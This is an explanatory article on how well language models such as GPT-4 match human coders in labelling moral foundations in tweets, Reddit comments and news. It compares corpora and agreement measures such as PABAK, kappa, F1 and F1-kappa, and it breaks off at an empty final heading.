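# How closely language models agree with human raters on moral and value labels

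## What is labelled, who labels it and how agreement is scored

Moral annotation means reading a text and recording which moral concerns or values it expresses, or reading about an action and recording how acceptable it is. Psychologists, political scientists and computational linguists use the labels to study how moral language spreads through social media, how it precedes violent protest and how it relates to charitable giving. They also use the labels to train programs that label larger collections. For a long time only people did the labelling. Some human raters are trained coders, who learn a written guide and usually practise using it before they start. Others are crowdworkers, paid online raters with little or no training in the scheme. Researchers have recently begun giving the same texts to large language models, general-purpose programs such as GPT-4 and Claude that follow written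 instructions, because a model can label a large collection at a small fraction of the cost.

To test whether a model's labels can stand in for human ones, a study has the model label texts that people have already labelled, then compares the model's agreement with the human labels to the agreement among the humans. The result depends a good deal on decisions that have little to do with the model: which labels the raters choose from, who the raters are, how the study combines their differing labels into one, and which statistic it uses to measure agreement.

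### Three kinds of label

Most of the research uses moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral intuition that Haidt and Joseph formulated in 2004 (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*). The theory holds that moral intuitions in all cultures grow from a few innate concerns, each with a virtue and a matching vice. Care is concern for suffering, and its vice is harm. Fairness covers justice, rights and cheating. Loyalty covers standing by one's group and betraying it. Authority covers respect for legitimate leaders and traditions, and their subversion. Sanctity, which many papers call purity, covers the sacred, bodily cleanliness and the degradation of either. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) gives "Stand with our troops - they sacrifice everything for our freedom" as an example of loyalty.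 One text can carry several foundations. In *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction*, Lin, Hoover and colleagues (2017) expect a tweet asking the Lord to protect everyone on the East Coast during Hurricane Sandy to carry both care and purity.

Schwartz values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The original version has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, so that neighbouring values have related motives and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. A later version divides the circle into nineteen values. If a coder were given the invented post "I turned down the promotion to keep my evenings free for painting", they would mark self-direction and might add that the writer places it above achievement.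 A coder looking for moral foundations would probably mark nothing, since Schwartz values cover motives in general and several, such as hedonism and power, have no particular tie to right and wrong. *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality* (2023) describes both theories as well-known models of human values, and uses moral foundations because a large collection of tweets labelled for them was available. The availability of labelled data probably also explains much of why more studies use moral foundations than Schwartz values.

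A moral acceptability rating is a rater's judgment of an action. For example, a rater might read "A cashier hands a customer ten dollars too much in change, and the customer keeps it" and label the action "wrong" or "acceptable", or rate it on a scale from 1 (very wrong) to 5 (entirely fine).

Labelling the values a text expresses and judging whether an action is right are different tasks, although papers often discuss them under one name. Zangari and colleagues distinguish predicting the moral values in a text from testing whether a model's own answers align with moral values. The same sentence can be used for both tasks. For example, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure people's own morality, contains the item "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". An anarchist and a police chief can both label this sentence as expressing authority,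 but they would give different answers when asked how far it is true. Raters who disagree about what a text expresses may do so because one of them misread it, whereas raters can disagree about whether an action is wrong even when both understood the text. High agreement between a model and humans on labelling is therefore weak evidence about the model's moral judgment, and vice versa.

The line between the tasks is less clear in practice, because raters often have to guess what a writer meant. In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) discuss a message that calls everything going on with abortion reprehensible. The message is plainly moral, but its foundation depends on who wrote it. It is probably fairness, through women's rights, if the writer is a secular liberal, and probably purity if the writer is a conservative Christian, but the coder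 sees only the text. The coding guide therefore tells coders to rely mainly on explicit signals and to infer intent only where the inference is strongly defensible. It also warns against purely literal readings, under which an owner's threat to murder an adorable dog would count as harm.

### Three corpora and their raters

Three collections of labelled text lie behind most studies of moral foundations, and their makers held different views about what makes a good rater.

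Hoover and colleagues built the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC) from 35,108 tweets on seven subjects, including Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. Thirteen undergraduate research assistants labelled the tweets after repeated training sessions, and at least three of them coded each tweet. They marked virtues and vices separately, which gives ten moral labels, and used an eleventh for tweets without moral content. In the early stages the team discussed disagreements and sometimes changed labels, but it did not push hard for agreement. Hoover and colleagues argue that there is no objective criterion for checking labels of moral sentiment, that the nearest substitute is consensus among some group of people, and that training coders until they rarely differ only hides real ambiguity. They therefore asked coders to be consistent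 but discouraged shortcuts that would raise agreement by compromising a coder's own judgment.

The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus (MFRC) also used trained coders, with at least three per comment. Its comments come from twelve Reddit forums on US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. Unlike the Twitter scheme, its scheme divides fairness into equality (concern for equal outcomes) and proportionality (concern that people receive what they have earned). It also has a "thin morality" label for comments that are moral in tone but don't fit any foundation. Later users of the corpus usually drop these distinctions. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) merge equality and proportionality back into fairness, treat thin-morality comments as having no foundation, and combine each Twitter vice with its virtue, so that all the corpora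 have the same five yes/no labels.

The third collection, eMFD, consists of news articles and is named after the word list built from it. For *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021) recruited 854 crowdworkers in the United States, of whom 557 finished. After a short online training, each worker received articles one at a time, together with one randomly assigned foundation, and highlighted the passages that reflected it. This produced 63,958 highlights in 1,010 articles. Hopp and colleagues consider the light training an advantage. They argue that moral judgment is a fast, intuitive reaction, so a large, varied crowd comes closer to capturing the public's sensibilities than a few experts deliberating over a text, who capture their own. They also cite six earlier annotation studies in which extensive coder training improved neither reliability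 nor validity.

Who the raters are could matter more for moral labels than for most labelling work. Ten of the thirteen Twitter coders placed themselves on the liberal side, two on the conservative side and one in the middle. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, they endorsed care at 3.67 on average and purity at 1.46. Hoover and colleagues had not yet tested whether a coder's politics affects the labels, but published these data so that others could. Hopp and colleagues matched their crowd of annotators to the US population by gender and party. The crowd still leaned slightly left, but they found no significant effect of this on the annotations.

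The table gives the sizes of all three corpora and the agreement among their human raters, as Skorski and Landowska report them. Agreement is measured with PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. For a yes/no label, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree on half the texts. In the "any foundation" row, a text counts as positive if it has at least one of the five foundations. Ratings per text is the number of ratings divided by the number of texts.

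| | Twitter (MFTC) | Reddit (MFRC) | News (eMFD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 33,686 tweets | 17,885 comments | 54,867 segments |
| Raters | 23 trained coders | 6 trained coders | 654 crowdworkers |
| Ratings | 128,454 | 61,226 | 73,001 |
| Ratings per text | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| PABAK, care | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| PABAK, fairness | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| PABAK, loyalty | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| PABAK, authority | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
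| PABAK, sanctity | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| PABAK, any foundation | 0.34 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Several of the counts differ from those in the original papers. Skorski and Landowska report fewer tweets and ten more coders than Hoover and colleagues. The news corpus varies most, because its size depends on how researchers divide the articles. Nguyen and colleagues split the same 1,010 articles into sentences and get about 34,000 texts. Two studies that both used the eMFD data may therefore have scored their models on rather different texts.

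The texts in the news column have 1.3 ratings each on average, so at least two thirds of the segments have a single rater and the agreement figures come only from the rest. The highlighting task also produced only positive labels. A worker who was looking for loyalty and left a passage blank gave no information about whether it expresses care. Skorski and Landowska point out that the "any foundation" label is unreliable for this reason, and the perfect 1.00 in the table reflects the missing negatives. The table doesn't show whether the low values for the individual foundations are due to using crowdworkers instead of trained raters, because the corpora also differ in text type, segmentation and whether raters labelled one foundation at a time or all at once.

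### Agreement on labels that rarely occur

In the Twitter and Reddit columns, coders seem to agree fairly well about each foundation (PABAK between 0.52 and 0.83) but much less well about whether a text has any foundation at all (0.34 and 0.38). This is partly because disagreements about separate foundations can add up. The larger reason is probably that each foundation is uncommon, so two coders agree on most texts simply because both leave the label off.

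PABAK can be high even when two coders never give a label to the same text. Suppose each coder gives the label to a share p of the texts, with p below one half and no overlap between them. They disagree on a share 2p and agree on the rest, so PABAK is 1 − 4p. If each coder labels 2 percent of the texts, PABAK is 0.92.

The corpora contain cases close to this. In an early set of 4,191 tweets about Hurricane Sandy, Lin and colleagues found purity in 159, or 3.8 percent. They chose PABAK because the labels were so unbalanced, and reported values from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Those terms come from a widely used scale for interpreting kappa, on which "almost perfect" starts at 0.81. Two coders who each marked purity in 3.8 percent of the tweets, but never in the same tweet, would get a PABAK of 0.85 and be rated "almost perfect". The scale's terms were meant for ordinary kappa and do not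 carry over to PABAK. Reddit sanctity, the best figure in the table above, is open to the same doubt. Nguyen and colleagues count a comment as positive if at least one coder marked it, and by that rule 9.8 percent of the Reddit comments have sanctity. Two coders who disagreed on every one of those comments would still agree on 90.2 percent of the corpus and get a PABAK of 0.80. The reported value is 0.83. The comparison is rough, since most comments had more than two coders and the two papers processed the corpus separately, but the values are close enough to give little reason to think that coders usually found sanctity in the same comments.

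Hoover and colleagues report both PABAK and Fleiss' kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Judged by PABAK alone, betrayal in the All Lives Matter tweets (0.88) and loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets (0.87) seem equally reliable, but kappa is 0.06 for betrayal and 0.64 for loyalty. A majority of coders marked betrayal in only 40 of 4,424 All Lives Matter tweets, and loyalty in 523 of 5,257 Black Lives Matter tweets. The most extreme case is purity in a set of tweets collected for hate speech research, where PABAK is 0.98, kappa is 0.10, and only six of 4,961 tweets have the label by majority.

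Kappa falls when a label is rare, even if the raters behave no differently, which is why Hoover and colleagues added PABAK. Suppose a rater finds 80 percent of the texts that have a label and wrongly marks 11.6 percent of those that lack it. If half the texts have the label, this rater's Cohen's kappa against the reference is 0.68. If one text in twenty has it, kappa is 0.35. How common a label is in a corpus depends on how the texts were selected. Hoover and colleagues judged that a random draw of tweets would contain too little moral language, so for each subject and each virtue and vice they took the 500 tweets that an automatic word-similarity score ranked highest, then added 500 with scores near the average. Hopp and colleagues dropped articles that contained no words from an older moral dictionary. Kappa is therefore probably higher on these corpora than it would be on a random sample.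 It is safest to read kappa and PABAK together with the label's frequency, but many papers give only one of the three.

### From several raters to one reference label

To score a model, a study usually needs a single answer per text, called the reference label. Hoover and colleagues used a majority rule that gives a text a label if at least half of its raters chose it, so two raters out of four are enough. Most of the election tweets had four raters. Of the labels assigned to election tweets with an even number of raters, 60.7 percent were chosen by exactly half of the raters. Requiring more than half would have removed all of those labels.

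Under the any-rater rule, a text gets a label if at least one rater chose it. Nguyen and colleagues apply this rule to all three corpora, and 22.3 percent of their tweets are then labelled with sanctity. The majority counts that Hoover and colleagues give for purity and degradation add up to about 9 percent of the corpus. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because a tweet that one coder marked as purity and another as degradation could miss the majority on both. Even so, more than half of the tweets in which at least one rater saw sanctity seem to lack it under the majority rule. A model that assigns labels sparingly will therefore score well against the majority labels but miss many of the any-rater labels. Some researchers avoid both rules and estimate the most probable label from how reliable each rater appears to be, as in Dawid-Skene estimation.

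### The measures, on one set of counts

Every common measure of agreement on a yes/no label comes from four counts: the texts that both the tested rater and the reference mark (a), those that only the tested rater marks (b), those that only the reference marks (c), and those that neither marks (d). The total number of texts is n.

Raw agreement is the share of texts on which two raters give the same yes or no answer. Chance-corrected measures compare it with the agreement expected by chance. They all have the form (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They differ mainly in how they calculate expected agreement. Cohen's kappa works for two raters and uses each rater's own rate of saying yes. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters, averages over all pairs, and uses a single pooled rate. Krippendorff's alpha is nearly the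 same calculation as Fleiss' kappa, but it is based on disagreement and includes a small correction for sample size. It also allows for missing ratings and for ordered or numerical scales, where small differences count less than large ones. PABAK sets expected agreement at one half regardless of the label frequencies.

The remaining measures treat one side's labels as correct. Precision is the share of the rater's marks that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's marks that the rater finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rater's accuracy on texts that have the label and its accuracy on texts that lack it.

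These counts are invented, but the pattern is common in moral labels. Trained coder A marks 50 of 1,000 texts as expressing sanctity. Coder B also marks 50, and a model marks 150. With A as the reference, both coders mark 20 texts (a), only B marks 30 (b), only A marks 30 (c) and neither marks 920 (d). For the model, the counts are a = 40, b = 110, c = 10 and d = 840.

| Measure | Formula | Coder B | Model |
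|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (a + d) / n | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | (raw − e) / (1 − e), with e = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n² | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Fleiss' kappa | as above, with e = q² + (1 − q)² and q = (2a + b + c) / 2n | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| PABAK | 2 × raw − 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Precision | a / (a + b) | 0.40 | 0.27 |
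| Recall | a / (a + c) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [a / (a + c) + d / (b + d)] | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The coders agree on 940 of the 1,000 texts, so raw agreement is 0.94. Each labels 5 percent of the texts yes and 95 percent no, so by chance they would both choose yes for 0.25 percent and both choose no for 90.25 percent, an expected agreement of 0.905. Cohen's kappa for coder B is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. The model labels three times as many texts yes, which lowers the expected agreement to 0.815. Its raw agreement is 0.88, so its kappa is (0.88 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815), or 0.35.

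The model and the human coder score the same or nearly the same on Cohen's kappa and F1. The model scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.84 to 0.68), and the human scores higher on PABAK (0.88 to 0.76). All of these calculations are correct, so a paper that used only one measure could accurately report that the model matches people, does better or does worse, depending on the measure.

The measures give different results because they weight missed labels and wrongly added labels differently. The model correctly marks 20 more texts than coder B but also wrongly marks 80 more. Balanced accuracy divides the correct marks by 50 and the wrong marks by 950, so one hit rate rises by 40 percentage points while the other falls by a little over 8. PABAK counts every text equally, so the 80 new errors outweigh the 20 new correct marks. F1 ignores d, the many texts that nobody marks, and here the extra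 correct marks and extra errors happen to cancel out. Cohen's kappa comes close to F1 when d is very large, as it usually is with rare labels.

Chance-corrected measures also limit the score of any rater whose overall rate differs from the reference's. If the model had found all 50 of A's texts and still marked 150, its kappa would have been only 0.46, though its balanced accuracy would have reached 0.95. A model that applies a coding guide more liberally than the coders did will score lower on kappa for that reason alone. Whether this penalty is appropriate depends on the purpose. The difference in rates is serious for someone estimating how often people invoke sanctity, who would get 15 percent from the model and 5 percent from either coder. But someone who wants a shortlist for people to check would much prefer the model, which misses 10 of A's texts, to coder B, who misses 30.

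Coder A is only another rater, so we cannot tell from the table whether the model's 110 extra texts are false alarms or cases that A missed. If no objective criterion exists, as Hoover and colleagues hold, that question may not always have an answer. Using several coders for the reference helps, but a human rater whose own vote counted toward the majority then has an advantage over the model, unless the study removes that vote before scoring.

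F1 scores are hard to interpret or compare across papers unless each paper states how it averaged them. The figures above are for the "yes" label. Some studies average F1 over "yes" and "no", which would raise coder B from 0.40 to 0.68 and the model to 0.67 without changing any labels. Others average over the five foundations, either by giving each foundation equal weight (macro-averaging) or by pooling all the counts first (micro-averaging), which makes common labels such as care count the most.

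### Measures for ratings on a scale

Acceptability ratings are numbers, as are Schwartz value labels when raters score each value's strength. Studies usually compare these ratings by correlation or root-mean-square error. The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together along a straight line. Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared difference between the model's ratings and the human ones, in the units of the scale. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it rates every action exactly one point more acceptable than people do, it has a correlation of 1 but an error of one point. If it gives every action the same middling score, it can have a small error when human ratings cluster near the middle, even though its scores don't distinguish worse actions from better ones.

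Agreement scores also depend on whether the model is compared with one person's rating or the average of many. Averaging removes much of the individual noise, so a model will usually correlate better with the mean of thirty raters than with any one of them. A fair comparison scores both the model and a single human against the mean of the other raters. Comparing the model's correlation with the mean to the typical correlation between two individuals makes the model look better than it is.

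### What counts as matching a human

A human baseline is a human rater's score, measured in the same way as the model's. Parity means that the model scores at least as well as the human rater on the stated measure. Lin and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2017, before today's language models. They trained a small neural network on their Hurricane Sandy tweets and gave it facts from Wikipedia about the people and organisations mentioned. The reference labels were the majority vote of three trained coders. A fourth person, with minimal training, labelled 300 of the tweets, and the study scored both this person and the network against the reference labels by F-score, in percent.

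| | Fourth coder | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Fairness | 76.6 | 72.3 |
| Loyalty | 62.2 | 69.5 |
| Authority | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Purity | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Non-moral | 77.9 | 69.2 |

Lin and colleagues concluded that the program performed comparably to a single human annotator, and the figures for care and authority support that. But the baseline was lenient, because this annotator, the fourth coder, had much less training than the coders who made the reference labels. At the corpus-wide rate of 3.8 percent, 300 tweets would contain about eleven cases of purity, so the seven-point gap on that label may reflect only one or two tweets. Because the comparison uses only the F-score, readers cannot tell whether the program reached 76.3 on care by making the same kinds of error as the fourth coder or by marking far more tweets and so catching more of the right ones.

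## GPT-4 and open models against six trained coders on Reddit

*Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) compares models with trained coders on the Reddit corpus. It scores each coder against the others, then scores each model on the same texts against the same reference. This is a stricter test than the 2017 hurricane study, which compared a program with one lightly trained person. The models are GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (Llama-70B), Llama 2 with 7 billion (Llama-7B), and two from the French company Mistral: the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and the larger Mixtral. None had extra training on moral labels.

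The models were first scored in the usual way, against the majority vote of all the coders. GPT-4 had the highest F1 over the five foundations, at 0.55. GPT-3.5 reached 0.50, Llama-70B 0.45, Mixtral and Mistral 0.43 each, and Llama-7B 0.30. An F1 of 0.55 would be poor in most text classification work, but whether it is poor here depends on what a person would score on the same comments.

### What the team removed first

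The corpus as Bulla and colleagues received it had 5,366 comments on everyday moral life, 5,351 on US politics and 7,169 on French politics. Before scoring anything they made these cuts:

- They dropped all the French politics comments, because the coders agreed too little on them.
- They dropped the "thin morality" label, which they considered ambiguous.
- They dropped comments that had both a "non-moral" label and at least one foundation, to limit ambiguity.
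- They dropped comments with a single rater, and ratings that coders had marked as unsure, to reduce "subjectivity and possible noise".

This left 2,837 everyday comments and 2,757 comments on US politics, about half of each set and together 31 percent of the corpus. Bulla and colleagues published the comparison with human coders only for the everyday comments, because they judged that the US politics comments gave comparable insights. The published comparison therefore covers at most 16 percent of the corpus.

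The cuts favour clear cases because of how the comments were coded. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) told coders to choose "not confident" when more context might have changed the label, or when two foundations seemed equally present and the text didn't settle which applied. Coders often lacked context because they saw each comment without the post it replied to. Like the Twitter corpus team, Trager and colleagues also told coders not to put agreement ahead of their own judgment. Much of what Bulla and colleagues removed as noise is therefore material that Trager and colleagues had deliberately kept.

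The filter on contradictory labels may have removed only comments where "non-moral" and a foundation each had votes from half the coders, or it may have removed every comment where one coder saw nothing moral and another named a foundation. The second, stricter filter would have removed most of the disagreement about whether a comment is moral. The first seems more likely, since the remaining coders still differed from their colleagues on that question in about 12 percent of cases, though the dropped thin-morality labels could explain some of this.

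Filtering raises the scores of both models and coders, and it is hard to say which gain more. GPT-4 scored 0.61 against the majority on everyday comments and 0.49 on US politics, where the coders agreed less, so harder texts lower a model's score and presumably a coder's too. One filter clearly helps the coders, because it leaves out the comments each coder felt unsure about, while the models had to answer every comment that remained.

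### Two prompts and six held-out coders

Each model labeled the comments under two sets of instructions. In the one-step version, a single prompt asked whether the comment had moral content and, if so, which foundations it expressed. In the two-step version, the first prompt asked only whether the comment was moral. If the model answered yes, a second prompt asked for a yes or no on each foundation.

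The two-step prompt raised GPT-4's F1 against the coders' majority label from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.50 to 0.48. GPT-4 improved because the one-step prompt had led it to label far too many comments moral. It caught 99 percent of the moral comments, but the coders agreed with only 57 percent of its moral labels. (The paper lists 99 percent as precision and 57 percent as recall, but the other scores in the same table fit only if the two are swapped.) With two steps, both figures were around 80 percent. Adding twelve worked examples to the prompt also raised Mixtral's F1 from 0.43 to 0.48.

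Bulla and colleagues compared the models with human coders using a leave-one-out design. For each of the six coders, they collected the comments that the coder and at least two others had labelled. They built a reference from the other coders' labels, assigning a comment a foundation if at least half of those coders had chosen it. They then scored the held-out coder and every model against that reference, and averaged the results across the six rounds.

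When one coder is held out, one vote is often enough to meet the "at least half" rule. By Trager and colleagues' counts, about three quarters of the everyday comments had exactly three coders, so holding one out leaves two, and one vote is half of two. Suppose each coder marks loyalty in 5 percent of comments, and at least one of the two remaining coders marks it in 8 percent. The held-out coder's recall then cannot exceed 0.63, even if all of their marks are right. A model that marks loyalty more often is not bound by this limit. GPT-4 applies labels more often than the coders do, so the design probably helps it somewhat.

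### Scores against the average coder

The table gives F1 on everyday comments, averaged over the six rounds with more weight for coders who contributed more labels. It shows each model with the prompt that gave it the best overall score, which was the one-step prompt for GPT-3.5 and the two-step prompt for the others.

| | Coders | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-70B | Mixtral | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
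| Care | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Purity | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| All five | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On the easiest part of the corpus, GPT-4 reaches 0.66 and trained coders reach only 0.59, which makes GPT-4's 0.55 look much better. Llama-70B, an open-weight model, is two points behind the coders.

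These gaps depend on how the scores are averaged. If every coder counts equally, GPT-4's lead shrinks to three points (0.60 to 0.57), and Llama-70B falls nine points behind the coders, at 0.48. On authority, the coders lead GPT-4 by 0.22 to 0.18. The prompt matters as much. GPT-4 scores 0.56 with the one-step prompt and GPT-3.5 scores 0.57 with the two-step prompt, both below the coders. Each GPT model reaches parity with the coders under only one of the two prompts, and Bulla and colleagues base their verdict on that one.

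GPT-4's lead on care seems solid, because care is common in these comments and GPT-4 is well ahead on the weighted score. On fairness, GPT-4 is close to a tie. Bulla and colleagues suggest that loyalty, authority and purity are inherently ambiguous, since people and models both do badly on them, and that the theory may need revisiting for these values. The rarity of these labels could explain part of the poor performance. By majority vote, Trager and colleagues found care in 1,062 of the roughly 5,400 everyday comments, against 183 for loyalty, 153 for purity and 141 for authority. F1 tends to be low for rare labels, because a modest number of false positives can outnumber the true positives.

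### Scores against the best coder

An average can hide a wide spread, so Bulla and colleagues also compared the models with the best coder for each foundation. The GPT-4 figures are for the two-step prompt.

| | Best coder: precision | recall | F1 | GPT-4: precision | recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Fairness | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
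| Loyalty | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Purity | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| All five | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

GPT-4 equals the best coder on every measure for care. Their F1 scores for fairness are also nearly equal, but the coder marks fairness sparingly and is usually right, whereas GPT-4 finds most of the cases but about half of its fairness labels are wrong. Replacing this coder with GPT-4 would about triple the number of comments marked for fairness.

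The gap on authority, where the best coder's F1 is 0.67 and GPT-4's is 0.23, probably rests on only about four comments. Every recall figure that Bulla and colleagues report for authority in this comparison, for the coder and all seven systems, is 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1, which would be very odd if the reference contained many more comments with that label. If there were four, the coder applied the label to eight comments and found all four, while GPT-4 applied it to about 21 and found three. Missing one of the four would have lowered the coder's F1 to about 0.55. The recall figures for loyalty and purity are multiples of 1/18 and 1/14, which suggest about 18 and 14 positive comments. With so few cases, the best of the six coders ranks first partly by luck. The evidence that GPT-4 applies these three labels too often is stronger, because the pattern appears for all three and also in the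 scores against the full majority.

### Moral or not

On the simpler question of whether a comment has any moral content, the coders have a higher F1 score than GPT-4 (0.84 vs. 0.81), but GPT-4 has higher accuracy (0.94 vs. 0.88).

One coder, Annotator00, accounts for most of this contradiction. Annotator00 mostly labelled comments as non-moral and left the moral ones without annotations, so that coder's share of the data contains almost no positive cases. With so few positives, a few false alarms lower F1 sharply. GPT-4's F1 against the reference labels for that share is 0.20 and the coder's is 0.67, though both are right on at least 97 percent of the comments.

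| Held-out coder | Coder's F1 | GPT-4's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator00 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Annotator01 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Annotator02 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Annotator03 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Annotator04 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Annotator05 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

GPT-4 beats four of the six coders, although it leads Annotator02 by only one point. Without Annotator00, the plain average is 0.82 for the coders and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore did better on this question than the published totals suggest. The totals also don't show that three coders scored about 0.90 and the other three about 0.70.

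### F1-kappa: putting people and models on one scale

Corpus papers usually report human agreement as Fleiss' kappa, and model papers usually report F1. Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi (2025) point out in *Underperformance or Pluralism* that readers cannot compare the two. On the Reddit corpus, GPT-4's F1 is 0.55 and the coders' Fleiss' kappa is 0.36, but this does not show that GPT-4 does better. Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond chance, while F1 scores one set of labels against another that is treated as correct, without correcting for chance. Standard kappa also assumes that each rater picks exactly one category per text, but a Reddit comment can have several foundations.

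Their measure, F1-kappa, starts from F1 and then subtracts chance in the way kappa does. For a single foundation it works as follows.

1. Hold out one coder. For each text, let f be 1 if this coder marked the foundation and 0 if not. Let m be the share of the other coders who marked it. If two of three others did, m is 2/3, and no vote turns it into a yes or a no.
2. Add up f × m over all the texts. This is the coder's credit: a mark that two of the three others share earns 2/3 of a point.
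3. Divide the credit by the number of marks the coder made to get precision, and by the sum of m to get recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, as usual.
4. Work out what a coder marking at random would score. Let p be the share of texts that the coder marks and q the average of m. Random marks would have a precision of q and a recall of p, so the expected F1 is E = 2pq / (p + q).
5. Average F1 and E over the coders, giving more weight to those who labelled more texts. Then F1-kappa = (F1 − E) / (1 − E).

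A model is scored by replacing the held-out coder's answers with the model's in steps 2 to 4, while still leaving that coder out of the reference. The overall score weights each foundation by how often coders use it.

In the invented sanctity counts from the previous section, coder B and the model both had an F1 of 0.40, but the model's F1-kappa is slightly lower because it marked more texts than coder B did. Coder B and the reference coder each marked 5 percent of the texts, so E is 0.05 and F1-kappa is 0.35 / 0.95, or 0.37. The model marked 15 percent, so E is 0.075 and F1-kappa is 0.325 / 0.925, or 0.35.

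These are exactly the Cohen's kappas of the same two raters, as is always the case with two raters and one yes/no label. If j is the share of texts that both mark, F1 is 2j / (p + q). Substituting this and E into the formula gives (2j − 2pq) / (p + q − 2pq), which is Cohen's kappa. The two kinds of measure are therefore closer than the paper suggests, since correcting an F1 score for chance turns it into a kappa. With more coders, F1-kappa is roughly an average of the kappas between each coder and the rest. This explains why, in the paper's synthetic tests with five simulated annotators and 500 samples, F1-kappa stayed close to Fleiss' kappa at every level of agreement, while plain F1 rose and fell with the frequency of the label. The method adds a way to handle several labels and missing ratings, and the rule that people and models are scored against the same reference.

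On the Reddit corpus, with the two-step prompt, GPT-4 scores 0.48 and the coders 0.43.

| F1-kappa | Coders | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Fairness | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Loyalty | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Purity | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| All five | 0.43 | 0.48 |

This is better evidence for GPT-4 than the leave-one-out F1 scores. The reference keeps the coders' split and uses no 50 percent threshold, so the any-rater effect described above cannot explain GPT-4's lead. GPT-4 also leads despite the chance correction, which tends to penalise a rater who marks much more often than the others. However, the paper gives no margins of error, and the two-point gap on authority is probably too small to be meaningful.

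### Whether the average coder is a fair bar

Bulla and colleagues suggest that a model can outscore people at a task people define because the reference is an average of human judgments, and GPT-4's answers may be closer to that average than a single person's are. Each coder's own habits lower their score when the other coders' labels form the reference.

To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose each coder follows a shared reading of the texts with probability r and otherwise marks at random, at the label's usual rate. (The synthetic data for F1-kappa came from a similar process.) Two such coders would have a kappa of r² with each other. A rater who always gave the shared reading would have a kappa of r with each coder. If the coders' kappa of 0.43 is r², then r is about 0.66, so this rater would score 0.66, compared with GPT-4's 0.48. Under these assumptions, GPT-4 would follow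 the shared reading about 73 percent of the time and a typical coder about 66 percent.

That is an advantage over one coder, but research teams usually take the majority vote of three or more, which cancels out many individual quirks. Under the same assumptions, the majority vote of three coders would have a kappa of about 0.84 with the shared reading, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4. These figures are rough because real coders' quirks are not random. Still, they suggest that beating the average coder is a reason to use GPT-4 in place of one panel member, but not much of a reason to replace the whole panel.

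The human baseline is also unusual. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then chose their main coders partly for how reliably they agreed with others, so the baseline is higher than ordinary trained coders would set. But the instruction not to aim for agreement lowers it. The coders all came from one private university, leaned liberal and had wealthier households than the average American. A coder who disagreed with the rest may have read the comment well from another point of view, but the leave-one-out score counts that as an error. Skorski and Landowska object to fixed reference labels of this kind altogether.

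### Newer models on the same corpus

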